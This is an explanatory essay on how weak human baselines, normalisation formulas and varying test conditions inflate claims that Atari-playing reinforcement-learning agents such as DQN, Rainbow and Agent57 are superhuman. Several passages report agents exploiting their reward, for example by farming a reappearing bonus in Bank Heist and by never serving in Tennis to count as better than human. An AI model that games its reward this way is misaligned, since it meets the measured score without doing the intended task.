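# How human baselines and test protocols inflate claims of superhuman AI performance

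## What the Atari claims said and how they were scored

Between 2013 and 2020, researchers at DeepMind, an AI company in London, built programs that learned to play Atari 2600 games and reported that they played at or above human level. Each claim compares a program's score with a human baseline, which is one person's score or the average of several people's scores. The protocol is the set of conditions under which each side plays, including how long it may play, how many attempts it gets and which attempts count. Changing the baseline or the protocol can move the same program from below human level to above it, so the claims are hard to interpret without knowing who the human players were and how both sides played.

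### The console and its emulator

The Atari 2600 was sold for over a decade, starting in 1977. More than 500 games exist for it, including Space Invaders and Pac-Man. It is a very small computer, with a 1.19 MHz processor, 128 bytes of working memory, and cartridges that usually hold two to four kilobytes of game code. The picture measures 160 by 210 pixels. A joystick with nine positions and a single button gives the player 18 possible actions.

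An emulator is a program that imitates a console's hardware so that its games can run on a modern machine. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) added a layer to an open-source emulator called Stella so that another program could play the games. At each step, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) gives the program a screen image, accepts one of 18 actions, and returns the change in score and a signal if the game has ended. An episode is one play from the start to game over or a time limit. The console drew 60 frames a second, but the emulator can run up to 6,000, so a hundred hours of play can take one hour.

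Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test general competence, and chose Atari games because they vary widely, pose interesting problems, and come from designers with no stake in the experiment. They tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on fifty others, drawn at random from 123 that met their conditions. For comparison, they had someone who had never played an Atari 2600 game play five episodes of a few games. On Seaquest, a submarine game, this beginner averaged 156 points and their best learning program 665. They did not claim superhuman play from this result, and wrote that they did not aim at "exhaustive or accurate human-level benchmarks".

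### How DQN learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the reward that follows. In ALE, the reward is the change in the game's score. Earlier Atari agents mostly relied on hand-designed features, such as detectors for coloured objects. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced these features with a neural network and named the result the Deep Q-Network (DQN).

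The network receives the last four images, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It needs several because a single image would not show which way a ball is moving. For each available action, it outputs a number, Q, which estimates the future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest Q, but occasionally it picks one at random, which lets it try moves it would otherwise reject based on its current estimates.

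At first the estimates are worthless. To improve them, the training procedure compares the Q of the action just taken with a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(next situation, next action)

Here r is the reward from the action, and max Q is the network's highest value estimate for any action in the situation that followed. The discount factor γ, a little under 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each update shifts the network slightly toward the target, and over many updates the value of a point spreads back to the moves that led to it. Consecutive images are too similar for steady learning, so DQN stores recent experience and trains on random samples from it.

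During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, however many points the game awarded, so DQN could not learn to prefer a large prize to a small one. The 2015 version used a discount factor of 0.99 and made 15 decisions a second, so a point ten seconds away counted for about a fifth as much as an immediate one. That is a handicap in games like Montezuma's Revenge, where a player can go a long time without scoring. The settings were the same for every game, except that in 2013 DQN processed every third frame of Space Invaders instead of every fourth, because the blinking lasers were invisible when it used every fourth frame.

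### From "human expert" to "human-level"

The 2013 paper covered seven games. Mnih and colleagues wrote in the abstract that DQN "surpasses a human expert on three of them": Breakout (168 points on average against the expert's 31), the racing game Enduro (470 against 368) and Pong (20 against −3). They called its performance on Beam Rider (4,092 against 7,456) "close to human performance" and acknowledged that DQN was far from human performance on Q*bert, Seaquest (1,705 against 28,010) and Space Invaders. They reported little about the expert except that the expert's scores were medians after around two hours of play on each game.

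In February 2015, *Nature* published the team's enlarged study, which covered 49 games. The title now included "human-level", and in the abstract the team described DQN's level across the whole set as "comparable to that of a professional human games tester". Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) were more exact in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's summary for general readers. They wrote that DQN performed at "more than 75% of the level of a professional human player" in more than half the games.

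That percentage is a human-normalised score. Raw points do not compare across games, since a good score is a few hundred in Breakout and tens of thousands in Atlantis. The team therefore rescaled each game so that random button-pressing came out at 0% and the tester at 100%:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) reprinted the raw scores for all 49 games. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7 points, the human tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's human-normalised score is therefore 100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or 1,327%, meaning that it beat random play by about thirteen times as many points as the tester did. This percentage depends as much on the tester's margin over random play as on DQN's, so a better tester would have lowered it.

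| Game | Random play | Tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Video Pinball | 16,256.9 | 17,297.6 | 42,684.1 | 2,539% |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.9 | −2.5 | 143% |
| Ice Hockey | −11.2 | 0.9 | −1.6 | 79% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 20,181.8 | 5,286.0 | 26% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,366.7 | 0 | 0% |

Video Pinball has one of the highest percentages of all because the tester barely beat random play, and the formula divides by that very small gap. DQN's raw score was about two and a half times the tester's. In another set of measurements, where games started partway through, from positions in human play, the human average on Video Pinball (15,641) was lower than the random-play average (20,452). The formula then divides by a negative number, so a better agent gets a lower percentage. Van Hasselt and colleagues list 2,670% for their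 own improved agent on this game, but the formula gives that figure only if the minus sign is dropped.

The Nature team set the threshold for "human-level" at 75%. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021), a re-implementation, reports that DQN met it in 29 of the 49 games. In the reprinted scores, DQN reached 100% or more in 23 games. In the other six of the 29 (Enduro, Fishing Derby, H.E.R.O., Ice Hockey, Q*bert and Up and Down), the tester outscored DQN, but the game still counted as human-level. In Ice Hockey, the tester beat the console's team by about a goal on average, while DQN lost to it by more than one.

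The human scores had also changed since 2013. On Space Invaders, the 2013 expert scored 3,690 points and the 2015 tester scored 1,652. DQN's 1,976 in 2015 is 121% of the newer baseline but would be about half of the older one. The two baselines are not strictly comparable, because one is a median and the other an average, but the choice between them determines whether DQN beats the human on this game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still applies the same rescaling and credits its human scores to Mnih and colleagues, and its human score on Seaquest is 42,055. Against that reference, DQN's result on Seaquest drops from 26% to 12%.

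Later accounts have been even less precise. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), DQN reached human-level play on six games in 2013 and on 49 in 2015. In fact, DQN beat earlier programs on six games in 2013 and was tested on 49 in 2015.

### All 57 games

By 2020 the usual set had grown to 57 games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented an agent that "outperforms the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games". Scores were calculated with the 2015 formula, but the agent now had to exceed 100% on every game. Some rival agents had higher averages but failed outright on particular games. MuZero, also from DeepMind, scored 27,469% on Beam Rider and no better than random play on Venture. Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames of training. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of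 continuous play at normal speed.

In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games. The median answer gave a 10% chance of this by 2021. In *Atari early*, a post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, Grace (2020) judged that Agent57 had probably met the condition somewhat before then. Grace also noted that the human baseline appeared to come from the 2015 study's testers for 49 of the games, while its origin for the other eight was less clear. The testers did not seem to be top players, since a casual online search turned up higher scores for a few of the games.

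### What "superhuman" can mean

People use "superhuman" to mean better than a typical person, better than a practised player, better than the best player on record, or better than any human could ever be. These standards are far apart.

A low score can be enough to beat a typical person. On Seaquest, the hand-designed program of 2012 already did so, if the beginner who scored 156 points is typical. The tester who scored 20,182 on the same game had practised, though only briefly, and DQN scored far below that.

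*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) collected human world-record scores for 58 games. On the scale where the tester is 100%, the median record is about 4,400%. Rainbow, an agent that adds six later improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200%. When the games were rescaled so that the record counted as 100%, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record on two games. The comparison puts Rainbow at some disadvantage, because record holders had played for several hours and Rainbow's episodes stopped at 30 minutes. Even so, a program can score double the human baseline and still be far below the best human scores.

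Judging whether a program is better than any human could be requires knowing the game's highest possible score, which a table of past scores does not show. For Skiing, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give that score as −3,272, compared with −17,098 for random play and −4,337 for the human baseline. A perfect run therefore has a human-normalised score of 108%, the most any agent can achieve. In Breakout, a score of 108% would be only a couple of points above the human tester's.

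DeepMind's claims are about practised players, but they rest on the scores of a tester who had about two hours of practice per game. This kind of reference was called an "expert" in 2013, a "professional" in 2015, and "average human" performance by Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues in 2020. Toromanoff and colleagues call the 2015 reference a "beginner" baseline and think it misleading to claim superhuman play based on it. The Agent57 team partly agreed, writing that the baseline was "potentially underestimating human performance relative to what is possible". The tester's 31.8 points at Breakout are too weak a reference to show whether DQN was better or worse than good players.

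### Where the comparison can go wrong

The human reference score is the most vulnerable part of the calculation, since a low one raises every percentage that researchers compute from it. The conditions of play also affect the agent's score. Toromanoff and colleagues note that in Atlantis, where a trained agent never dies, a 30-minute limit gives six times the score of a five-minute limit. In the original ALE, the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result, so an agent can score highly by memorising a sequence of moves. Training is noisy, so the score also depends on which runs researchers choose, how they average them, and which moments in training they report. For Agent57, the researchers averaged six runs and took the highest point that the average reached during training.

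## The human player behind the 100 per cent mark

In DeepMind's 2015 results, 100% on a game is the average score of one professional games tester. The tester practised each of the 49 games for about two hours, then played about 20 episodes of it, each lasting at most five minutes. The tester could not pause and played without sound, because DQN received only images.

At that rate the whole set took 98 hours of practice and at most 82 hours of scored play, so one person could produce the entire baseline in about a month. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, which at 60 frames a second is about 38 days of continuous play, or some 460 times the tester's practice time. This imbalance favours the agent, but the tester had the advantage of prior knowledge. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that people start a game already knowing that ladders are for climbing and skulls should be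 avoided, which DQN had to learn from the score.

### One person, twenty episodes

Twenty episodes are enough to average out a good deal of luck. They say nothing about how much people differ from one another, because the same person played all of them. If the players are a random sample and share the episodes equally, the uncertainty in an average human score has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between people) / k + (variance between one person's episodes) / n

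Here k is the number of people and n is the total number of episodes. Suppose that people's true averages on some game typically differ by 10 points, and that luck typically shifts the score of a single episode by 10 points as well. If one person plays 20 episodes, the variance is 100 + 5, so the result is typically off by about 10.2 points. If that person plays 2,000 episodes, the error is still 10.0 points. If five people play four episodes each, for 20 episodes in total, the error falls to 5 points. Testing several people also lets researchers estimate the first term, the variation between people, which is impossible with a single player.

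Scores on these games can differ greatly between human players. In Seaquest, the 2012 beginner averaged 156 points, DeepMind's tester averaged 20,182, and the 2013 "expert" had a median of 28,010. Toromanoff and colleagues list a record of 999,999. These people did not play under the same rules, and a record is a single best game, but differences in the rules are unlikely to explain a factor of 129 between the beginner and the tester. Pong is a closer comparison, since both of DeepMind's players had about two hours of practice. The 2013 expert lost to the console by three points, and the 2015 tester beat it by nine. This gap is either a difference between two people or, if the same person played both times, evidence that one person's score can change from one measurement to the next.

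Later writers have tended to overlook that the human baseline comes from a single player. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) calls it the "Human Average Score Baseline" and treats 100% as the average human level, but the score is an average of one person's episodes, not of different people's scores. It is not known whether the tester was better or worse than the average person after two hours of practice.

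### Three sets of human scores

Some tables use human scores that differ from the tester's. The human score for Pong is 9.3 in some tables and 14.6 in others, and authors credit both to the same 2015 study.

The original human score on Pong is 9.3. Van Hasselt and colleagues print the same figure and state that they took their human and random scores from the 2015 study. Their human score on Pong is 15.5 under "human starts", a test in which games start partway through and only points scored after the starting position count.

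The 14.6 appears in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Wang, Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind released in November 2015. They changed DQN's network so that it separately estimates how good a situation is and how much each action adds to it. They tested the new network on 57 games and reported human-level play on 42. In the main text they explain where the starting positions for the human-starts test come from, but not who produced the human scores.

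Those scores cannot all be new measurements. On 16 of the 49 games that both tables cover, the human score matches the 2015 one to within a tenth of a point, which would not happen if someone else had played. Of the other 33 scores, 23 are higher and 10 are lower. Most likely, someone at DeepMind replaced or re-averaged part of the original data. A longer time limit might explain the big rises in Beam Rider, Enduro and Seaquest, where a player who stays alive keeps scoring, but it does not explain why the human score on Ms. Pac-Man fell by more than half. The human-starts column is close to the later table on Seaquest and to the 2015 table on Ms. Pac-Man, so it may draw on the recordings behind both.

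Results for single games depend heavily on which table of human scores is used. The last two columns below show DQN's 2015 scores after applying the usual formula, first with the original human scores and then with the later ones.

| Game | Human, 2015 table | Human starts | Human, later table | DQN on the 2015 table | DQN on the later table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 9.3 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 132% | 112% |
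| Beam Rider | 5,775 | 14,961 | 16,927 | 120% | 39% |
| Enduro | 310 | 740 | 861 | 97% | 35% |
| Seaquest | 20,182 | 40,426 | 42,055 | 26% | 12% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693 | 15,375 | 6,952 | 13% | 30% |
| Assault | 1,496 | 629 | 742 | 246% | 604% |
| Fishing Derby | 5.5 | 5.1 | −38.7 | 94% | 172% |
| Q*bert | 13,455 | 12,085 | 13,455 | 78% | 78% |

On Beam Rider, DQN beats the human in one table and does far worse than the human in the other. Across all 49 games, these changes partly cancel out: with the later human scores, DQN reaches the 75% threshold for "human-level" on 26 games instead of 29, and its median score falls from 93.5% to 79.3%. The 2015 headline claim would still hold in a weaker form, but claims about particular games often would not.

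The later table became the common one. Toromanoff and colleagues reprint its scores and cite the 2015 study as the source, but that study gives 9.3 rather than 14.6. The Agent57 team's human score for Skiing and the human score for Seaquest in the 2026 paper on world models for Pong also come from the later table, so the scale is still in use more than a decade after the tester played. Grace asked where the human scores for the eight games outside the original 49 came from. They were in DeepMind's own tables by the end of 2015, though that does not show who played.

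### World records as the reference

Toromanoff and colleagues took the world records from Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps video-game high scores, as it stood on 25 July 2019. Three of the 61 games they tested, Double Dunk, Elevator Action and Tennis, had no registered record. For a few others, the site gave a playing time or a distance, and the team calculated the score from that.

The records have a median of about 4,400% on the tester's scale and a mean of about 99,300%, but one game dominates the mean. In Video Pinball, the record is 89,218,328 points and the tester beat random play by fewer than 2,000, so the record is about 4.6 million per cent on that scale. This game accounts for about 85% of the mean, which would be roughly 15,000% without it. The median is therefore the more reliable summary, and by that measure a typical record is 44 times as far above random play as the tester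 was.

The tester was weaker at some games than at others. The next table shows the tester's scores from the later set, rescaled so that random play is 0% and the record is 100%.

| Game | Tester | Record | Tester as a share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | −4,337 | −3,272 | 92% |
| Pong | 14.6 | 21 | 85% |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 38 | 78% |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 101,800 | 68% |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 999,999 | 4.2% |
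| Breakout | 30.5 | 864 | 3.4% |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 104,159 | 1.6% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 1,219,200 | 0.4% |
| Video Pinball | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | 0.002% |

An agent that outscores the human tester has little left to gain in Skiing and Pong, but in Breakout it may have covered only a thirtieth of the distance to the record. The claim that an agent "exceeds 100% on all games" does not distinguish between these achievements.

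Amidar, a maze game, shows what happens to one result when the reference changes. The agent of Wang and colleagues scored 2,354.5 points, against 5.8 for random play and 1,719.5 for the tester:

with the tester as 100%: 100 × (2,354.5 − 5.8) / (1,719.5 − 5.8) = 137%

with the record as 100%: 100 × (2,354.5 − 5.8) / (104,159 − 5.8) = 2.3%

Both figures are correct. The first shows that the agent outplayed someone with two hours of practice, but it doesn't support a claim about good Amidar players, since the best known one scored over 40 times as much. Even an agent that scored 12,996 points, or 758% of the tester's level, would be only 12.5% of the way to the record.

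Toromanoff and colleagues also built their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, which adds to Rainbow a method that predicts the whole range of possible future scores, not only their average. After 200 million frames of training per game, its median score was 3.1% of the record. It beat the record on four games but scored below 10% of it on most.

Their account of why the agents fall so far short suggests that the agents lack more than stamina. In Bowling, a perfect game of strikes earns 300 points in one large reward, but training counts every reward as at most 1. The agent therefore learns to avoid strikes and spares and to knock the pins down one at a time. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while picking it up lets the player fly on. Agents do not learn that the fuel is useful, and soon die. In Bank Heist, the agent found that a bonus reappears after a change of level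 and spent the rest of the game collecting it repeatedly. A person who understood these games would not play them this way, yet on Bank Heist the agents that Wang and colleagues tested score well above the 100 per cent mark set by the human tester.

### Is a record a fair reference?

A record is the single best game out of a very large number played by many people, whereas an agent's reported score is usually an average over about a hundred episodes. Unless the record holder matches the record in every game, their average is lower, so an agent whose average equals the record is already the stronger player. A score below 100% on the record scale therefore does not show that an agent plays worse than the best humans usually do. Settling that would require the record holders' ordinary scores, and Toromanoff and colleagues list only the records.

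Toromanoff and colleagues also tested how much the record holders' longer playing time matters by removing the agents' 30-minute limit. Rainbow-IQN then beat four records instead of one, so the limit had prevented some superhuman results. But its median score rose only from 2.8% to 3.1%, so lack of time was not what held the agent back on the typical game.

High-score archives have had disputed entries, and a false record makes every agent measured against it look worse than it is. But a few fraudulent records could not explain the overall result, because the median would still be about 3,300% without the ten records that are highest on the tester's scale.

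A more serious weakness is that people have tried harder to set some records than others. The record for Star Gunner is 77,400 points, less than eight times the tester's score, while the record for Kangaroo is over 400 times the tester's. Star Gunner's record is probably low because few people competed, not because the game leaves less room for improvement, since agents have scored well above it. In 2015, the best DeepMind agent of Wang and colleagues scored 125,117 on Star Gunner and 11,477 on Assault, where the human record is 8,647. It had passed the best listed human scores on both games four years before anyone made the comparison, though under test conditions that were easier for agents than the later ones.

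The tester is still not an adequate reference for superhuman play. The records are a demanding and uneven standard. Beating one is strong evidence for a claim about that game, but an agent can fall short of one by a factor of two and still play better than nearly everybody. Rainbow-IQN's median shortfall is a factor of 30, which is much harder to explain away.

### The tester as a mark of reasonable play

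The Agent57 paper concedes that the baseline may be too low but defends it as a mark of "reasonable performance". On this view, passing 100% on a game shows that an agent can play it competently, and passing 100% on all 57 shows that it fails at none of them. To measure this, the paper caps each game's score at 100%, so that a very high score on one game cannot make up for failure on another.

This defence of Agent57's achievement is sound, because an agent that reaches the tester's level on Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing has solved problems that DQN could not. Fan correctly objects that capped scores hide how good an agent is once it has passed the tester, and that MuZero overtakes Agent57 when the cap is removed. But the cap was meant to measure breadth. The problem arises when people mistake breadth at a modest level for superhuman play.

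Even as a standard of modest skill, the 100% mark varies across games. In the basketball game Double Dunk, random play loses by 18.6 points and the tester lost by 16.4, so only 2.2 points separate 0% from 100%. An agent can reach 100% and still lose every game badly, which is hard to call reasonable performance. In Skiing, 100% requires a nearly perfect run.

Wang and colleagues had already run into this problem, and they changed the formula to get round it. When they compared a new agent with an older one, they divided the difference by the gap between random play and whichever was better, the human or the older agent:

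improvement = (new agent − older agent) / (max(human, older agent) − random)

On Double Dunk, their new agent scored 0.1 and the older one −5.5. On the ordinary human scale these scores are 850% and 595%, an apparent gain of 255 percentage points. Their formula gives an improvement of 43%, which better describes a gain of 5.6 points. The formula corrects comparisons between agents when the human score is very low, but comparing an agent with people still requires a better human score.

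### Speed of learning

Fan argues that a superhuman agent should learn faster than people as well as play better, and converts training frames into playing time to show how far agents fall short. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames of a game, or 52.7 years of continuous play. Fan adds that no human can have set a record with that much practice, because the games are not that old.

This is a fair complaint about the method, but it concerns how fast an agent learns rather than how well it ends up playing. An agent that needs 50 years to learn Breakout and then plays better than anyone alive is superhuman at Breakout, even though it learns far more slowly than an agent that reaches the tester's level in two hours and never improves. DeepMind's 2015 and 2020 claims were about how well the trained agent plays, so slow learning does not count against them.

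Practice does affect the choice of human reference. The tester's scores show what one person could do after two hours, while the records show what some people can do after much longer. Neither is matched to the agent's experience. DQN spent 38 days on each game, which would be a long training period for a person. Two hours is too little human practice for comparing how well each side plays after ample time to learn.

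Claims of human-level learning speed need a measurement of how fast people learn, which some lack. Fan, Xiao and Huang (2021), in *GDI*, conclude that their agent has "human-level learning efficiency" because it trained for less than a month and a half of game time. That is the amount DQN used, and several hundred times the tester's two hours. Fan's review defines learning efficiency as the score divided by the number of training frames. If the score is the mean on the tester's scale, the GDI agent is about a thousand times as efficient as Agent57. But this measure ranks agents against one another and includes no figure for how fast a person learns.

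### Records that agents have beaten

After 2019, researchers began reporting how many records their agents beat. Fan and colleagues counted them for their own agents and several earlier ones, using a list of records that covers all 57 games. GDI-H3, the stronger of their two agents, varies how adventurously it plays. A controller tracks which settings have brought high scores and uses those more often. In the later *Learnable Behavior Control*, Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) trained several networks together and used a similar controller to choose how to blend the networks' decisions. This agent, LBC, beat 24 records. The playing times in the table assume 60 frames a second.

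| Agent | Year | Training frames per game | Playing time | Records beaten, of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2017 | 200 million | 39 days | 4 |
| R2D2 | 2018 | 10 billion | 5.3 years | 15 |
| Never Give Up | 2020 | 35 billion | 18.5 years | 8 |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 100 billion | 53 years | 18 |
| GDI-H3 | 2021 | 200 million | 39 days | 22 |
| LBC | 2023 | 1 billion | 6 months | 24 |

MuZero belongs between Never Give Up and GDI-H3. In Fan's review, which includes MuZero, at least 35 of the 57 records remained unbroken, so MuZero beat at most 22.

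Fan and colleagues had their own agents to promote, and their counts are slightly generous because they treat a score equal to the record as beating it. In Pong, for example, the listed record is 21 points, the score at which the game ends, so an agent can equal it but never exceed it. They count four beaten records for Rainbow, while Toromanoff and colleagues found two using a different list and a different set of published scores. A difference of one or two between agents in this table therefore means little, but the rise from 4 to 22 with the same amount of training is too large for such discrepancies to explain.

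The stronger claim did become true for a growing number of games. Fan and colleagues name Road Runner, Seaquest and James Bond among the games on which GDI-H3 reached the highest score ever recorded. Six years earlier, DQN had reached 26% of the tester's level on Seaquest. When Agent57 passed the tester on all 57 games in 2020, it also passed the best listed human score on 18 of them, which would have supported a much stronger claim for those games. On the other 39, it beat the human baseline but not the best human score.

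The two scales still give very different results for the same agent. GDI-H3's median score is 1,146% when the tester's score counts as 100%, and 51% when the record does. Fan and colleagues list Amidar among the games that are still hard for GDI-H3. LBC's mean score is over 10,000% on the tester's scale, but it left 33 records unbeaten. In the LBC paper, Fan and colleagues write that the usual baseline "greatly underestimates the ability of humanity", and they base their own claim of superhuman play on the 24 games where LBC beat the record.

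## Time limits and other conditions of play

An Atari score also depends on how long the game may last, what the agent is told about lives and buttons, how quickly it can act, and how the emulator counts points. These conditions vary from paper to paper, and changing any of them can raise or lower a score even when the player's skill stays the same.

### Episode length

In DeepMind's 2015 study, the tester and DQN both had at most five minutes per episode. Many later papers, including the one that introduced Rainbow, gave agents 30 minutes. In many games the longer limit hardly matters, because the agent dies early. Rainbow averages 173 points in Breakout under either limit. But in a few games a capable agent almost never dies, so its score grows with the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues recorded the same agents' scores after 5 minutes, after 30 minutes and with no limit. Between 5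 and 30 minutes, Rainbow's score rose from 129,392 to 858,765 in Atlantis and from 370 to 2,333 in Enduro, more than sixfold in both.

A longer time limit favours the agent if the human score comes from shorter games. The human tester scored 310 at Enduro under the five-minute limit. Rainbow scores about 120% of that in five minutes and about 750% in 30 minutes. The later table of human scores lists 861 for Enduro, which probably comes from longer play, since neither Rainbow nor Rainbow-IQN averaged more than 383 in five minutes.

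A time limit instead hurts the agent when the comparison is with world records, which took people several hours to set. In the percentages below, 0% is random play and 100% is the world record.

| Agent | Limit | Median | Mean | Games above the record, of 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| Rainbow | 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| Rainbow | None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |
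| Rainbow-IQN | 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| Rainbow-IQN | None | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Up and Down is the only game in which both agents beat the record within 30 minutes. The other records they beat are all in games that they can play without end: Atlantis and Defender for both agents, and Asteroids for Rainbow-IQN only. Toromanoff and colleagues stopped these games after 100 hours, treated the scores as infinite and counted them in the mean as 200% of the record. Atlantis and Defender account for about nine-tenths of the rise in Rainbow's mean when the 30-minute limit is removed. Its median barely changes, because removing the limit affects Rainbow's score in only four of the 61 games tested.

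Counting an endless game as superhuman is generous in Defender, where Rainbow can survive for longer than any person could stay awake but scores slowly. At the pace it kept between the fifth and the thirtieth minute, it would have about 3 million points after 100 hours, half the human record. At its pace in Atlantis over the same interval, it would pass the record after about six hours, which is comparable to a long human session.

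A time limit also makes good agents impossible to rank. When two agents both survive until time runs out, the gap between their scores reflects small variations in how fast they score points. In Atlantis, Rainbow-IQN is slightly ahead of Rainbow at five minutes and slightly behind at 30. A limit can also hide progress. Between 10 million and 200 million frames of training, Rainbow-IQN's score in Enduro rose from 341 to 373 with a five-minute limit, and from 1,380 to 5,147 with no limit.

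Bellemare and colleagues had put a time limit into the original ALE because a few games might otherwise never end. In Tennis, for example, random play loses far more points than it wins, so agents learn not to serve, and the score stays at 0. Rainbow's average is exactly 0. The tester lost by 8.3 points on average and random play loses by 23.9, so a score of 0 is 153% of the human baseline, and an agent can count as better than human without playing.

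### Lives and buttons

Most of these games give the player several lives. DQN's training episodes ended whenever it lost a life, but its test episodes ran until the game was over. Because no reward can follow the end of an episode, the agent quickly learns to avoid losing lives. Without this signal, losing a life brings no immediate penalty, and the agent has to learn from much later rewards that it matters.

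Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, reviewed how researchers were using ALE and found both practices common. They recommended ending training episodes only at game over, because the life signal is game-specific information and its benefit is doubtful. In some earlier experiments it had made agents perform worse. The signal is unfair mainly to other agents that train without it. People understand what a life is before they start, so in a comparison with human players the signal partly makes up for knowledge the agent lacks.

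The Atari console has 18 possible actions, but some have no effect in certain games. In Breakout, moving the joystick up or down does nothing. DQN and Rainbow chose only among the actions that had some effect in the game being played, so they had fewer useless moves to try. The 2015 DQN team listed the number of actions and the life count among the prior knowledge they gave the agent, according to the methods text reproduced in the blog post *Paper 35* (2020). They did not tell it what each action did. The set of useful actions also varies between versions of the software, and Toromanoff and colleagues attribute one failure to reproduce a Breakout result to this difference.

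Learning can become much harder when an agent must both start the game itself and choose from all 18 actions. In many games the player must press the fire button to start, or to continue after losing a life. With more actions to try, the agent takes longer to find the right one, and until it does, its stored experience fills with images in which nothing happens. Toromanoff and colleagues still prefer the stricter rules, because a general agent should be able to learn to press a start button.

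### Frame skipping and reaction time

DQN chose an action on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeated that action in between. Machado and colleagues explain that frame skipping makes the learning problem simpler and the program faster. It also prevents the agent from making the finest adjustments, whereas a human player can move the joystick at any moment.

The agent gains much more from its reaction time. The emulator waits for each decision and then applies it at once, so DQN can respond to anything on the screen within four frames, or 67 milliseconds. People typically need 200 milliseconds or more to respond to something they see. In games that depend on dodging and aiming, part of an agent's lead over the tester may therefore come from speed. The usual Atari scores do not measure how much, because the agents played without a human-like delay.

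Machado and colleagues considered letting the game run on while the agent computes. This would put the agent under some time pressure, but the results would depend on the computer's speed, and a fast enough machine would remove the delay. They instead chose sticky actions, in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action. This makes control less exact, but it is meant to stop agents from relying on memorisation.

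Some processing that seems to help the agent only gives it what human players already had. The console's hardware limits forced some games to draw certain objects only on every other frame, and the slowly fading glow of a 1970s television screen hid the flicker. Agents receive pairs of frames merged into one, which has the same effect.

### Reward clipping

DQN and Rainbow use reward clipping, which counts every reward as +1 or −1 during training, so that the same settings can work in games with very different scoring. The published scores use the full points, so the agents train for a different goal from the one on which researchers judge them.

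Reward clipping usually makes the agent look weaker than it could be. In Bowling, it gives the agent no reason to bowl strikes. Rainbow-IQN averaged 29.6 points out of a possible 300 after 10 million frames and 29.9 after 200 million, while the human tester averaged 160.7. The extra 190 million frames added only 0.3 points because the agent had already learned to do what training rewarded. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend using methods that let an agent learn from full-sized rewards.

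Clipping can also keep an agent in the easy part of a game. In Kangaroo, agents collect points on the first level and never try to reach the next. Toromanoff and colleagues suspect that clipping makes this worse, because moving up a level counts for no more than any other reward. Rainbow still scored 13,242 points, over four times the human tester's 3,035.

### Emulator faults

Some scores are wrong because the software miscounts. When a player reaches one million points in Asterix, the emulator reports a loss of one million, and the total returns to about zero. An agent that passes a million can therefore score lower than a weaker agent that never reaches it. Toromanoff and colleagues saw their first Rainbow agent climb to a million and then appear to collapse, although it was playing almost perfectly. The published Asterix scores of Rainbow and of Ape-X, another DeepMind agent, show the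 same pattern. The researchers also found the fault in Video Pinball and Defender. No real penalty in the 61 games exceeds 1,000 points, so they suggest ignoring any larger loss.

Human records may have a similar ceiling. Seven of the listed records, including those for Seaquest, Beam Rider and River Raid, are either 999,999 or 1,000,000, probably because the games' score counters ran out of digits. The record holders might have gone on scoring, so these records are only a lower bound on the best human play, and an agent that plays better may be unable to score higher.

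In BattleZone, and less often in Yars' Revenge, the emulator can get stuck. When it does, even 20 hours of random actions neither score a point nor end the game. One such episode can ruin a whole training run, which is a practical reason for some kind of limit.

Mistakes about time limits have also produced false results. The highest published score for Atlantis, 2,311,815, came from the paper that introduced Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used learning method. Toromanoff and colleagues judge the score almost certainly wrong because an agent could not score that much in 30 minutes; at Rainbow's pace, it would take about 80. The paper on C51, one of the methods that Rainbow combines, contained the same kind of error until its authors corrected it.

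### Rainbow under stricter rules

Toromanoff and colleagues combined their remedies in a set of rules called SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning algorithms). It builds on the recommendations of Machado and colleagues, who had kept a five-minute limit.

| Condition | Common earlier practice | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Longest episode | 5 or 30 minutes | 100 hours |
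| Longest time without any reward | No limit | 5 minutes |
| End of a training episode | First lost life | Game over |
| Actions available | Those with an effect in the game | All 18 |
| Repeated previous action | None | 25% chance |
| Reported score | Best agent found during training | Average of 100 consecutive training episodes |

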